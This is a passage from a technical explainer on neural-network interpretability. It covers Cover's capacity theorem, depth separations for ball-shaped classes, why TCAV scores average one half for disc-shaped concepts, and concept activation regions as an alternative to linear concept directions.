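More features make linear separation easier, even if nobody chooses them to suit the concept. Thomas Cover quantified this effect in the 1960s. There are 2ᵖ ways to assign p points to two classes, and his theorem counts how many of these labellings a flat boundary can produce when the points are in general position. The count depends only on p and on N, the number of adjustable parameters in the score. For a boundary through the origin, N is the number of dimensions, and a bias adds one. General position means that every set of N or fewer points is linearly independent when the points are written as vectors of length N. For lines in the plane with a bias, this rules out three points on one line.

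Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Call the count C(p, N) and add one more point. If some boundary that produces a given labelling of the first p points can pass exactly through the new point, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, so the labelling extends in two ways. If no such boundary exists, it extends in only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one adjustable number, so there are C(p, N − 1) labellings of the first sort. Hence

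C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1).

A single point can have either label, and working up from there gives

C(p, N) = 2 × [ (p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1) ].

For four points in the plane and a line with a bias, p = 4 and N = 3, so a line can separate 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If one text sits at each corner of a square, the two labellings that no line can separate are the XOR pattern and its reverse.

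A flat boundary with N adjustable weights can produce every labelling of p points when p is at most N, and exactly half of them when p = 2N. When N is large, this fraction falls sharply around p = 2N. With 1,000 weights, all but about one in a million labellings of 1,800 points are linearly separable, but only about one in 100,000 labellings of 2,200 points are. Cover's *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964) therefore defines the capacity of a linear classifier as two points per adjustable weight.

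Cover's report also extends the count to curved boundaries whose equations are linear in their adjustable numbers, because they become flat with a suitable choice of features. A line in the plane has three such numbers, a circle has four (h₁, h₂, h₁² + h₂² and a constant each need a weight), and a general quadratic curve has six. The capacity is twice that number, so it is 6, 8 and 12 points respectively. A circle's capacity for arbitrarily labelled points is only slightly higher than a line's, but a circle can perfectly separate a disc-shaped class from everything outside it, however many texts we add.

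This is why capacity is a poor guide to whether a linear probe can separate a particular concept. A probe on the eight-unit layer has nine adjustable numbers, so it can produce fewer than half of the possible labellings of 19 texts. Yet it classifies any number of texts as inside or outside the disc with 99.8% accuracy, because the layer's features suit that shape. Conversely, copying the plane linearly into a million-dimensional space doesn't let a probe produce any more labellings, because the points still lie on a plane and so are not in general position.

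Capacity matters a lot, though, when an analyst fits a concept direction to a small sample. Schmalwasser and colleagues, for example, used 120 images per concept, far fewer than the number of dimensions in their layer. Cover called a new point ambiguous if two boundaries that both fit the training examples perfectly classify it differently. If there are no more examples than dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous. For a random labelling in high dimensions, about half of new points are ambiguous with three examples per dimension, and about a tenth with eleven.

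Real concepts are easier than this, as Cover acknowledged. His count uses random labels and leaves out two facts: similar examples tend to cluster, and training methods tend to put the boundary midway between the classes. A concept vector built from 120 images can therefore still work well on new images.

Qi and Wei's networks learned the crescents and the concentric classes easily, but they fit random labels less well as the number of points grew. A network with three hidden layers of 32 units fit 500 randomly labelled points in the plane by dividing it into 4,212 patches, each with its own linear output. At 2,000 points the network's accuracy dropped, and at 10,000 it ended up with only 35 patches.

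### Balls in many dimensions

Eight units are enough for a disc in the plane, but a layer in a real network has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where the equivalent of a disc is a ball. A single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if it is wide enough. A line of theoretical work asks how wide it has to be, and whether a second hidden layer helps. (These papers count the output as a layer, so their "2-layer" networks have one hidden layer.)

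Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, constructed a function that depends almost entirely on the distance from the centre. A network with two hidden layers can compute it with a width that grows polynomially with the dimension d, but the error of a network with one hidden layer stays above a fixed constant unless its width grows exponentially with d.

A second hidden layer lets the network work in stages. The first layer approximates the square of each coordinate, these squares add up to the squared distance from the centre, and the second layer turns that sum into the desired output. With only one hidden layer, the output is a sum of functions that each vary in a single direction. If we break this output down into waves, they all run along those directions, or nearly along them once we weight the output by the data distribution. A rapidly oscillating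 radial function contains short waves in every direction, and in a high-dimensional space a modest number of directions covers almost none of these waves.

That function consists of many thin concentric shells with alternating signs, an unlikely shape for a concept. Safran and Shamir (2016), in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks*, therefore studied the plain ball, with a target output of 1 inside and 0 outside. They observed that the shell function can be built by adding and subtracting roughly d² ball functions. If one hidden layer of moderate width could approximate every ball very accurately under every data distribution, it could also approximate the shells, which Eldan and Shamir had ruled out. So for any ball, there is some data distribution under which one hidden layer needs exponential width to bring the mean squared error below a constant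 times 1/d⁴.

Safran and Shamir also trained networks to recognise a ball of radius 1, using 500,000 points in 100 dimensions with distances from the centre spread evenly between 0 and 2. A network with two hidden layers, of 100 and 20 units, learned the ball clearly better than networks with a single hidden layer of up to 800 units, although the largest of these had about eight times as many parameters. They attribute the gap to the limits their theorem describes. The theorem supports this explanation only loosely, because 1/d⁴ is one hundred-millionth when d = 100 and the experiment used a different distribution.

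Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019) narrowed the claim in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, showing that the hardness comes from functions that change very fast. One hidden layer whose width is polynomial in the dimension can approximate radial functions on the unit ball to any fixed accuracy if their slope never exceeds a fixed limit. The exponent grows steeply as the accuracy tightens, and no width polynomial in both the dimension and the accuracy works for all such functions. The edge of a ball is infinitely steep, but if a gap separates the concept examples from the others, a ramp across the gap can replace the edge. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (2021) shows that one hidden layer needs large width or large weights to approximate 2m thin shells, because no polynomial of degree up to m closely approximates their profile along the radius.

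All these results concern how closely a network's output matches the target values when the output is a plain weighted sum. A linear probe has an easier task because its score only has to fall on the correct side of a cut-off. The first stage of Safran and Shamir's construction is enough for this. It uses one hidden layer, with width proportional to d²/δ, to produce a sum within δ of the squared distance from the centre, with each coordinate's contribution capped at 4. A cut-off at 1 then correctly classifies every point whose squared distance is below 1 − δ or above 1 + δ. So a ball can be almost perfectly linearly separable after one hidden layer of moderate width, even where the network would need a second hidden layer to output 1 inside the ball and 0 outside.

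### What a softmax output layer requires

These constructions show that layers can flatten a curved boundary. Whether they do depends on training, which puts pressure on the last hidden layer in particular. A typical classifier uses that layer's activations h to compute a logit α·h + β for each class, with separate weights α and bias β for each. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities without changing their order, so the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit.

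The boundary between any two classes is flat. As Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, point out for lions and tigers, the two logits are equal where

(α_lion − α_tiger)·h + (β_lion − β_tiger) = 0,

which is a hyperplane. The lion side of it is a half-space. To win outright, however, "lion" has to beat every other class, so with K classes its region is the intersection of K − 1 half-spaces. Such a region is convex and has flat sides, but it need not extend to infinity, and other classes can surround it completely.

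The plane of tone and formality could also be the last hidden layer of a classifier with five classes. Suppose the logits are h₁ − 0.25 for "positive", −h₁ − 0.25 for "negative", h₂ − 0.25 for "formal", −h₂ − 0.25 for "informal" and 0 for "neutral". "Neutral" then has the highest logit in a square in the middle of the plane, where both activations lie between −0.25 and 0.25. With eight surrounding classes instead of four, the region could be an octagon. The classifier makes no errors on texts that follow these rules, but no single direction ranks the neutral texts above the rest better than chance, because of the same symmetry as with the disc.

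So even a class the network was trained on may lack a direction of its own in the last layer. Training rewards the network for scoring the correct class above each other class, and a different half-space can separate the class from each of the others, as with the zeros among Hajnal's digits.

The example also shows why a class's weight vector is an unreliable concept direction. The vector for "neutral" is (0, 0), which has no direction. Weight vectors affect the classifier's answers only through their differences, so adding (5, 3) to all five would shift every logit for a given input by the same amount and leave the probabilities unchanged.

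### Stripes across four classes

Users often ask about concepts that the network was not trained to classify. Crabbé and van der Schaar describe a classifier that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras, and ask whether its last hidden layer should contain a direction for "striped". The training labels name the animals but don't mark stripes, so training pushes the network to separate the four classes but does not directly push it to put tigers and zebras on the same side of a flat boundary. They note that probing experiments confirm the expectation that classes become linearly separable, but this does not carry over to concepts.

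Suppose a layer maps tigers to a tight cluster at (1, 1) in the plane, lions to one at (−1, 1), zebras to one at (−1, −1) and cows to one at (1, −1). A softmax layer that uses these four positions as its weight vectors classifies every animal correctly. A single direction separates the big cats, which lie above the h₁ axis, from the hoofed animals below it. No single direction separates striped animals from plain ones, because tigers and zebras occupy opposite corners, which is the XOR pattern again. Crabbé and van der Schaar argue that such a representation still encodes stripes well, since striped and plain animals form distinct clusters, and they propose representing the concept by a region that can have several pieces.

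The example depends on fitting four clusters into two dimensions. The midpoint between tigers and zebras is also the midpoint between lions and cows, so the hulls of the two groups meet. In three dimensions the four centres can be affinely independent, meaning they do not all lie on one plane, and then the hulls do not meet. More generally, K centres are affinely independent if no flat space of fewer than K − 1 dimensions contains them all.

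Affine independence makes any split of the centres into two groups linearly separable. To separate the striped classes from the plain ones, it is enough to find w and b such that w·μ + b equals +1 for the centre μ of each striped class and −1 for the centre of each plain one. This gives K linear equations in w and b, one per class. The centres are affinely independent exactly when the K vectors (μ, 1) are linearly independent, in which case the equations have a solution for any values on the right-hand side. The separation therefore exists even if the network was never trained on stripe labels.

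How well it works depends on how far the clusters are from the boundary. Suppose a third unit activates at 0.2 for tigers and 0 for the other three animals. The centres are now affinely independent, and solving the equations gives w = (−1, −1, 20) and b = −1. But each centre is only 1/‖w‖, or about 0.05, from the boundary, so even a small spread within the clusters would cause errors.

A more regular arrangement leaves far more room:

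| Class | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lion | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Zebra | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Cow | 1 | −1 | −1 |

These four points are all equally far apart, so they form a regular tetrahedron. The third activation is the product of the first two, which is the feature that separates XOR. It is positive for striped animals and negative for plain ones, and every centre is 1 unit from the boundary. "Big cat" still has its own direction, h₂, which is perpendicular to the direction for "striped".

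Image classifiers can approach this kind of arrangement late in training, a pattern called neural collapse. The examples of each class gather closely around their mean, and the class means move towards the corners of a regular simplex, the equivalent of a tetrahedron for K classes. To the extent that a network reaches this state, every concept that consists of whole classes has a direction in the last hidden layer, so the objection from the striped animals doesn't hold for that layer.

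Cover's counting argument matters again in a narrow layer, because K affinely independent centres need at least K − 1 dimensions. The standard version of ResNet50 has more than enough, with 2,048 units before the output and 1,000 classes. A language model typically has only a few thousand units in that layer but tens of thousands of possible output words and word fragments, so their centres cannot be affinely independent. By Cover's count, a flat boundary can then produce only a tiny fraction of the possible groupings. But the groupings that people care about, such as verbs or place names, are far from random, and training may well arrange the centres so that a flat boundary can separate them.

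Even in a wide layer, the class centres may lie close to a common plane, as in the example with the activation of 0.2. Earlier layers, which the output constrains less directly, may also spread each class over a large, irregular area, so knowing a class's centre doesn't help much in locating its examples.

The reply does not apply to concepts that vary within a class, such as whether a tiger is lying down or the photograph was taken at night. The network can separate the classes without arranging these concepts in any particular way, so they may form a direction, a disc or scattered patches inside each cluster. Complete neural collapse would remove them, because all photographs of tigers would have the same activations, and no boundary, flat or curved, could separate the tigers lying down from the rest.

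## What sensitivity to a direction shows when the class is a disc

A hidden layer can map inputs to a feature space where a single direction separates a disc-shaped class, even though no direction in the input space does. Sensitivity, the rate at which a class probability changes along a direction, can therefore differ greatly between the two spaces for the same class. Janik and Sankaran (2022) trained a network small enough to compare the two spaces in *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization*.

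### Searching through 500 random directions

Janik and Sankaran wanted to help users find concepts without first collecting example images. They proposed testing many candidate directions and keeping the few that matter, much as geneticists screen thousands of genes for a link to a disease. They tried the method on a simulated problem with known class boundaries.

They drew 2,000 points evenly from the square between −1 and 1 on both axes and divided them into three classes. The first class is a disc of radius 0.25 around the centre, which contains about 98 of the points. The second is the rest of the square above the horizontal axis, and the third is the rest below it. The disc has the same size and position as the disc of neutral texts in the earlier examples. The network takes the two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, as its input and has one hidden layer of 20 ReLU units, followed by a softmax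 output. Its training loss fell to almost zero, so it had learned both the circular boundary and the straight one.

Janik and Sankaran drew 500 random candidate vectors of length 1 in the hidden layer's 20-dimensional feature space. They computed the sensitivity of each class probability along each vector at all 2,000 points.

If none of the 500 candidates mattered, a significance test at the 5% level would still select about 25 by chance. Janik and Sankaran first considered ranking the candidates by their TCAV scores, the share of a class's points with positive sensitivity, and correcting the resulting p-values. But each candidate would have needed its own set of random comparison vectors, which is slow. Some vectors also had positive sensitivity at every point of the class, so their scores were at the maximum.

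They therefore used the standard deviation of the sensitivities over all 2,000 points, which takes their size into account, and computed a local false discovery rate from it. *Size, power and false discovery rates* (2007) defines this rate as the probability that a candidate is null, or uninteresting, given its test statistic. The method assumes that most candidates are null and fits a curve to the bulk of their values. If the curve predicts two candidates near some value and there are ten, the rate there is 0.2. Candidates far into the tails get a low rate and count as discoveries.

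Janik and Sankaran displayed the results by converting each 20-dimensional vector into an arrow in the square. For the two outer classes, the discovered arrows were mostly vertical, as expected for classes that differ mainly in height.

Their two descriptions of the disc do not quite agree. They write in the plot caption that the disc's discoveries point in a variety of directions, but in the text that the discoveries are at relatively small angles to the horizontal axis. A variety of directions would suit a circle, which has no preferred direction, whereas mostly horizontal arrows would suggest that left and right matter more for the disc than up and down. They give no count of the angles to settle the matter.

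### Why sensitivity varies most near a boundary

Janik and Sankaran also examined a single direction, that of the first hidden unit. They grouped the points into clusters by position and measured how much the sensitivity varied within each cluster. It varied most in clusters near the class boundaries.

The softmax function explains this. As before, let α be the weight vector that the output layer uses for a class. The sensitivity of the probability p of class k along a vector v is then

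pₖ × (αₖ·v − the average of α·v over all classes, weighted by their probabilities).

Where only two classes, k and j, have a noticeable probability, the sensitivity simplifies to pₖpⱼ(αₖ − αⱼ)·v. The product pₖpⱼ is 0.25 on the boundary, where both probabilities are one half. Where the network is 99% certain, the product is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. A network with almost no training loss is nearly certain about most points, so almost all its sensitivities outside a narrow strip along each boundary are close to zero. A cluster that includes part of such a strip contains both large and small sensitivities.

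The factor pₖpⱼ does not depend on v, so any direction that affects the two classes differently should produce high variation near a boundary. This variation is little evidence of which concept the direction represents, but it helps locate points near the boundary, which is one of the uses Janik and Sankaran suggest.

Their search would not have worked with logits, which Kim and colleagues used to define sensitivity. A logit in this network is a weighted sum of the hidden activations plus a constant, so its rate of change along v is αₖ·v at every point, and all 500 standard deviations would have been zero. More generally, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove in *E-TCAV* that whenever only such a linear step separates a layer from the logits, the TCAV score is 0 or 1, whatever the data.

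In the formula, the sensitivities depend on v only through the differences between the three values of α·v, and only two of those differences are independent. Steps within a subspace of at least 18 of the 20 feature dimensions therefore change no probability. A random vector has on average a tenth of its squared length in the remaining two dimensions and almost never has none there, so hardly any candidate is strictly irrelevant. A low false discovery rate thus identifies a direction whose sensitivities vary unusually widely compared with those of other random directions. The sensitivities for v and −v also have the same standard deviation, so the method can find an axis but can't tell which way along it the probability rises.

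### The disc in the input space

For the disc, the behaviour of sensitivity in the input space follows from symmetry. Suppose that the probability p of the disc class depends only on the distance r from the centre and falls as r increases. At a given point, p changes fastest along the line through the centre. Along a unit vector u, the sensitivity is

p′(r) × cos θ,

where p′(r) is the slope of p at that distance and θ is the angle between u and the line from the centre to the point. The slope is negative, so the sensitivity is positive exactly when cos θ is negative. If u points right, this is the left half of the disc, where a small step to the right leads towards the centre. In the right half, the same step leads away from it.

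For any direction, sensitivity is therefore positive on half the disc, so the TCAV score is always 0.5. The average sensitivity is zero, because each point has a counterpart on the opposite side of the centre with equal and opposite sensitivity.

The standard deviation is also the same in every direction. Since the average is zero, the variance is the average of p′(r)² cos² θ. Around any circle, cos² θ averages one half, so the variance is half the average of p′(r)², whatever u is. The variance is also the same in every direction over the full square, which Janik and Sankaran used. For u = (a, b), it is a² times the variance along x₁, plus b² times the variance along x₂, plus a term containing the product of the two sensitivities. A quarter turn of the square swaps the axes, so the first two variances are equal. A reflection reverses the sign of the product, so its average is zero. Since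 a² + b² = 1, the total equals the common variance for every u.

Suppose the logit of the disc class, against everything else, is 100(1/16 − r²). The probability is then 50% on the circle of radius 0.25 and 99.8% at the centre. At (0.2, 0) it is 90%, and a step of 0.1 to the right leaves the disc and reduces it to 6%. The same step from (−0.2, 0) raises it from 90% to 99.5%. The logit's sensitivity along x₁ is −200x₁, which has a standard deviation of 25 over the disc. The standard deviation is the same along any other direction. The TCAV score is 0.5 even though the class depends strongly on x₁.

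The outer classes behave differently because most of their boundary is straight. The upper class borders the lower one along 1.5 units of the horizontal axis and borders the disc along a half-circle 0.785 units long. If the probability changes equally steeply and within a narrow strip along the whole boundary, the mean squared sensitivity is proportional to the boundary's length, with each piece weighted by the squared cosine of the angle between u and the perpendicular to that piece. The straight part adds 1.5 to the vertical total and nothing to the horizontal one, while the half-circle adds 0.393 to each. The totals are 1.893 and 0.393, so the standard deviation is about 2.2 times as large vertically as horizontally. For the disc, both totals are 0.785. These results fit the vertical directions discovered for the outer classes and favour the caption's "variety of directions" for the disc.

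### Reading a TCAV score of one half

Researchers usually take a score near 0.5 to mean that a concept has little influence. Pahde and colleagues interpret scores this way and report each score's distance from 0.5. In *α-TCAV* (2026), Schnoor, Said and colleagues also call values near 0.5 neutral. Kim and colleagues' significance test treats a concept as related to a class only if the scores from repeated runs differ consistently from 0.5.

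This test would discard every direction in the input space of the disc. With about 98 points in the class, chance alone moves the score up or down by about 0.05, so a single run might well give 0.45 or 0.56. But as the earlier sections showed, the concept vector that a linear classifier finds for a centred disc is also due to chance. Since u and −u are equally likely and their scores add up to 1, the scores average 0.5 over many runs.

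For the disc, the sensitivities are large and cancel each other out. This differs from a concept the network ignores, where the probability does not change along the direction and the sensitivities are all zero. Because zero is not positive, the TCAV score is then 0, as Schnoor and colleagues point out. In practice, small errors in the estimated vector push these sensitivities slightly above or below zero, and the score can take any value.

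Kim and colleagues noted that the score could use the size of the sensitivities as well as their signs. Schnoor and colleagues do this by replacing each yes-or-no vote with a smooth function of the sensitivity, so that values near zero count as about one half, large negative values as nearly 0, and large positive values as nearly 1. This makes scores more stable for weak concepts, but it does not help with the disc. The votes for sensitivities of s and −s still add up to 1, so the average remains 0.5.

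A measure in which opposite signs do not cancel avoids the problem. Statisticians have long had the same difficulty when looking for the directions on which a function depends. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products* that the average gradient can identify a single relevant direction only if it is nonzero. For a function such as x₁², with data spread evenly around zero, the average gradient is zero. The usual remedy is the expected gradient outer product, a matrix H that contains the averages of all products of two partial derivatives. The mean squared sensitivity along u is uᵀHu, which *TrIM* (2024) uses to measure how much the function varies in that direction.

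For the vertical band from the earlier examples, H has a single nonzero entry, and the relevant direction is x₁. For the disc, H is a multiple of the identity matrix, which shows that the class depends equally on both dimensions. The TCAV score along x₁ is 0.5 in both cases.

### The same disc in feature space

In feature space, a single direction can raise the probability of the disc class everywhere. The simplest example uses the eight ReLU units from earlier, whose outputs add up to S. If the output layer uses a positive multiple of 0.63 − S as the logit, a step along −(1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) raises the logit by the same amount from every starting point, so the TCAV score is 1. In the input space, the same network's disc class has a score of 0.5, or very close to it, along every direction. The score may not be exactly 0.5 because the units' boundary is an octagon, which only approximates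 a circle.

With three classes, as in Janik and Sankaran's network, the sign of the sensitivity depends on how the classes rank by α·v. The highest value exceeds the weighted average over all classes at every point of the square, so the class with that value has positive sensitivity everywhere. The class with the lowest value has negative sensitivity everywhere. The sign varies from point to point only for the middle class.

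Barring ties, each random vector gives exactly one of the three classes a TCAV score of 1. Averaged over the classes, a third of random vectors score 1 and another third score 0. This explains why Janik and Sankaran found vectors with positive sensitivity throughout a class. They concluded that such vectors must have a p-value of zero, but their formula counts random comparison vectors with an equal score, so the p-value would typically be nearer to one third. Either way, the score can't rank the candidates, so replacing it was sensible.

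This also means that a perfect score in the last hidden layer is weak evidence that a concept matters. Even a meaningless random vector has a 50% chance of raising a given logit at every point, which would give it a perfect score. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) found related problems in an image classifier when they tested concepts against classes that should be unrelated, such as colours for "apron" and textures for "great white shark". The standard TCAV test reported a significant effect every time. They attribute this to the test's assumption that the scores of meaningless vectors follow a bell curve, which made it underestimate how widely those scores vary.

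*Cause and Effect* (2021) describes a case in an earlier layer. The training images had written captions, and the data were designed so that the caption "cat" was inconsistent with the class "dog". The sensitivity of "dog" to the caption "cat" was still positive for every image tested. A concept can therefore have positive sensitivity in feature space for every image without supporting the class in the data.

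### Turning a hidden direction into an arrow

The arrows in Janik and Sankaran's plot depend on how they converted vectors from feature space to the input space. Their hidden layer computes

h = ReLU(Wx + b),

where each of the 20 rows of W holds one unit's two input weights. Moving the input in the direction of a unit's weights raises that unit's activation, so they paired each unit with its weight vector. A vector v in feature space then becomes the arrow Wᵀv, which is the sum of the 20 weight vectors, each multiplied by the matching entry of v.

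This conversion treats all 20 units as active at once. In fact, a ReLU unit responds to a small change in its input only where it is switched on. To find the input direction that raises the score v·h fastest at a point x, we have to leave out the inactive units. The result is

WᵀD(x)v,

where D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) uses matrices of this kind to write out a whole ReLU network. As long as the same units stay active, the network is linear. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) accordingly describes such a network as a collection of linear models, each valid in its own region of the input space. The exact arrow is constant within each region and can change abruptly at its edge.

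For a class with a flat boundary, the shortcut can give the right direction. Two of our eight units point straight up and straight down. If v is 1 for the first, −1 for the second and 0 for the others, then Wᵀv is (0, 2). Of these two units, only the first is active above the horizontal axis and only the second below it. The exact arrow is (0, 1) in both halves, so the shortcut's arrow points the same way but is twice as long.

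For the disc, it fails completely. The direction for "inside the disc" is v = −(1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The eight weight vectors cancel, so Wᵀv is (0, 0) and there is no arrow to draw. The exact arrows are far from zero, and they point towards the centre from every side:

| Point | Directions of the active units | Wᵀv | WᵀD(x)v |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.2) | 0°, 45°, 90°, 315° | (0, 0) | (−2.41, −1) |
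| (−0.2, 0.5) | 45°, 90°, 135°, 180° | (0, 0) | (1, −2.41) |
| (−0.5, −0.2) | 135°, 180°, 225°, 270° | (0, 0) | (2.41, 1) |
| (0.2, −0.5) | 0°, 225°, 270°, 315° | (0, 0) | (−1, 2.41) |

The weights of a trained network will not cancel exactly, so Wᵀv will usually be a short arrow. Janik and Sankaran scaled every arrow to length 1, which hides how short it was. For example, if the weight vector that points right were 10% longer than the others, Wᵀv would be (−0.1, 0). After scaling, it would appear as a full-length horizontal arrow, although the disc is the same in every direction. This effect could produce either of their two descriptions of the disc, so the plot is poor evidence for both.

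The vertical arrows for the outer classes are more credible, but the conversion could bias them as well. Random vectors v produce evenly distributed arrows only if the weights in W are equally spread in both dimensions. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) examines the conjecture that training makes the first layer's matrix WᵀW resemble a power of the network's average gradient outer product. The proposed power is one half, which has been proved for linear networks with two layers. In Janik and Sankaran's problem, probabilities change more in the vertical direction overall, so under this conjecture arrows would lean that way before any selection. If we apply the power of one half to the boundary lengths calculated above, about 58% of random arrows would lie closer to the vertical than to the horizontal. This mild lean probably does not explain the pattern by itself.

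Converting the vectors also hides that most steps in feature space correspond to no change in the input. The inputs fill a flat square, which the layer maps to a folded two-dimensional sheet in a 20-dimensional space, and a random step almost always leaves this sheet. The same happens with the eight units. At the point (0.5, 0), the sensitivity to −(1, …, 1) is positive, and a step in that direction crosses the cut-off at S = 0.63 once each activation has fallen by 0.072. But five of the units started at zero, so they would now be at −0.072, which no ReLU unit can output.

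### Moving a point through the disc

Sensitivity describes the effect of an infinitely small step. Longer steps in a fixed direction in the input space add another problem, because they can pass through the disc and out the far side.

Pfau and colleagues tested how much the length of the step can matter. Their method, RCAV, moves the activations a finite distance along the concept vector and records the change in class probability. They used images of lymph node tissue and raised the contrast of the cancerous samples so that the network learned to rely on contrast. They then changed the contrast of each image by 3%, measured the effect on the prediction, and compared each method's ranking of the images with the ranking by measured effect. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. RCAV scored 0.85, while TCAV's sensitivities scored −0.09. Pfau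 and colleagues concluded that the gradient was a poor approximation even for such small changes.

For a disc, a finite step can change the result from neutral to negative. A step of length t along u brings a point closer to the centre only if the point starts more than t/2 behind the centre, measured along u. With t = 0.1, this is true of 37% of the points in the disc, compared with half for an infinitely small step. With t = 0.5, the full diameter of the disc, it is true of none. RCAV's overall score subtracts 0.5 from the share of points whose probability does not fall, so it would drop from 0 to −0.13 and then to −0.5. The opposite direction gives the same scores, and a class whose probability falls whichever way its members move is surrounded by other data.

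Points outside the disc can enter it, pass through it or miss it. A point at (−0.5, 0) that moves right enters the disc after 0.25 units, reaches the centre after 0.5 and leaves after 0.75. A point at (−0.5, 0.3) never enters, and its closest distance to the centre is 0.3, where the probability in the example above peaks at 6%. A point at (0.5, 0) moves away from the disc immediately.

The sensitivity at the starting point is positive for both of the first two, so it does not distinguish between them. Half of the points outside the disc have positive sensitivity to a step to the right, but only 10.6% of all outside points can reach the disc by moving right. Those points also need steps of different lengths. A step of 0.5 moves 5.2% of the outside points into the disc and every inside point out, so the disc still contains 4.9% of the points. Since the points are evenly spread, the same is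 true of a step of this length in any direction. To bring all the points into the disc, each would have to move its own distance straight towards the centre, or follow a path that bends towards it, as in the curved steering paths that some researchers now use.

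## Regions, local directions and quadratic probes in place of one direction

Although no single direction describes the disc of neutral texts in the plane of tone and formality, the disc can still be described simply, as a region, by its inward direction at every point except the centre, or by one quadratic formula. Researchers have built an interpretability method on each of these descriptions, and the methods need different amounts of data and computation.

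### Concept activation regions

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace linear separability with a smoothness assumption. They suppose that feature space divides into a concept activation region (CAR), where most examples have the concept, and a region where most lack it. Two nearby points in a densely populated part of the space should fall in the same region. The CAR can be a half-space, in which case one direction is enough, but it can also be a disc or several separate patches, such as the opposite corners that tigers and zebras occupied in the earlier example.

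To find the region, they compare how densely the two groups of examples surround a point. Take N positive examples pᵢ, N negative examples nᵢ, and a kernel κ that is larger for closer points. The concept density at h is

ρ(h) = (1/N) Σ κ(h, pᵢ) − (1/N) Σ κ(h, nᵢ).

The function is positive where concept examples predominate, negative where the other examples do, and close to zero far from both. The kernel is mostly the Gaussian one introduced earlier, where σ sets how far each example's influence reaches.

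With σ = 0.25 and a large sample, the density for the disc is 0.61 at the centre and 0.31 on the edge, and it reaches zero about 0.50 from the centre. The region of positive density is therefore a disc with twice the true radius. It contains every neutral text and about 15% of the others. Its balanced accuracy is 92%, compared with 69.8% for the best line. The region is too large because equal numbers of positive and negative examples give the neutral texts, 4.9% of the total, as much weight as all the others together.

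Every neutral text has a higher density than every other text, so the AUC is 1 and only the cut-off is wrong. A narrower kernel with σ = 0.05 shrinks the radius to about 0.31 and raises balanced accuracy to nearly 99%, but it needs more data. If 200 negative examples are spread over the square, about two-thirds of the texts outside the disc have no negative example within 0.05, so the estimated boundary becomes ragged.

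Computing the density at a new point requires comparing it with every stored example, so Crabbé and van der Schaar draw the region by fitting a support vector classifier with the same kind of kernel. The classifier gives each example its own weight and sets most weights to zero, keeping mainly the examples near the boundary.

The TCAR score, which replaces the TCAV score, is the share of a class's examples whose activations lie inside the concept's region. For the neutral texts and the concept "neutral", the TCAR score is close to 1 if the region is accurate, whereas the TCAV score along any direction in the plane is 0.5.

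### How the regions compared with human labels

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on three networks. One recognised handwritten digits from MNIST, one classified heartbeats in electrocardiograms (ECGs) as normal or abnormal, and one identified 200 bird species. The concepts included loops and vertical lines for the digits, types of abnormal heartbeat for the ECGs, and 112 visible features of the birds, such as wing colour. For each concept, they fitted a region and a linear classifier to 200 positive and 200 negative examples and tested both on 100 new examples.

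The regions were more accurate than the linear classifiers, especially in later layers. Layer width explains part of this. The last hidden layer of the digit network has only five units, too few for ten class centres to be affinely independent. By Cover's formula, a flat boundary in five dimensions can produce only 764 of the 1,024 ways to divide ten centres in general position between its two sides. For the remaining quarter or so, no direction separates even the centres. A different architecture might well have given each concept a direction.

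The same explanation can't hold for the bird test, because the network has 2,048 units in its last hidden layer and a flat boundary can usually fit 400 training examples there however they are labelled. Any advantage of the regions has to come from better predictions on new images. When Crabbé and van der Schaar repeated the test with ResNet50, the regions averaged 89% accuracy and the linear classifiers 87%, each plus or minus one point. Some of this gap may come from the training method, because they fitted the linear classifiers by stochastic gradient descent and the regions with a support vector solver.

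They also compared TCAR and TCAV scores with the share of each class's examples that have the concept according to human labels. The table gives the correlations across all class-concept pairs.

| Data | Units in the last hidden layer | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 5 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 32 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 2,048 | 0.86 | 0.52 |

Some TCAV scores looked plainly wrong. For example, they linked American crows to yellow wings and failed to link the digit 2 to curvature. Crabbé and van der Schaar concluded that the networks had learned the concepts as intended, but that the TCAV scores did not reflect this.

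However, the comparison favours TCAR because TCAR estimates how often a concept is present in a class, which is what the human labels record. TCAV measures whether more of the concept would raise the class probability, so its score can differ from the labels without being wrong. Suppose every zebra photograph was taken in daylight, and a layer encodes daylight but the output does not depend on it. TCAR would still give daylight a score of 1 for zebras.

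Sensitivity can also be negative for a concept that a class always has. When the network is nearly certain that an image shows an 8, the sign of the sensitivity depends on the few other digits that still have some probability. If the most likely alternative is a 0, and moving towards "loop" raises the logit for 0 more than the logit for 8, the probability of 8 falls. The negative sensitivity describes the network correctly, but it counts against TCAV in the comparison.

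The perfect correlation for digits shows that the five units separate the digits, but not that the network represents loops as a property that several digits share. In the labels, each digit either always has a loop or never does, so an analyst who can recover the digit from the activations can also recover "loop". The same would be true of an arbitrary group of digits with no feature in common.

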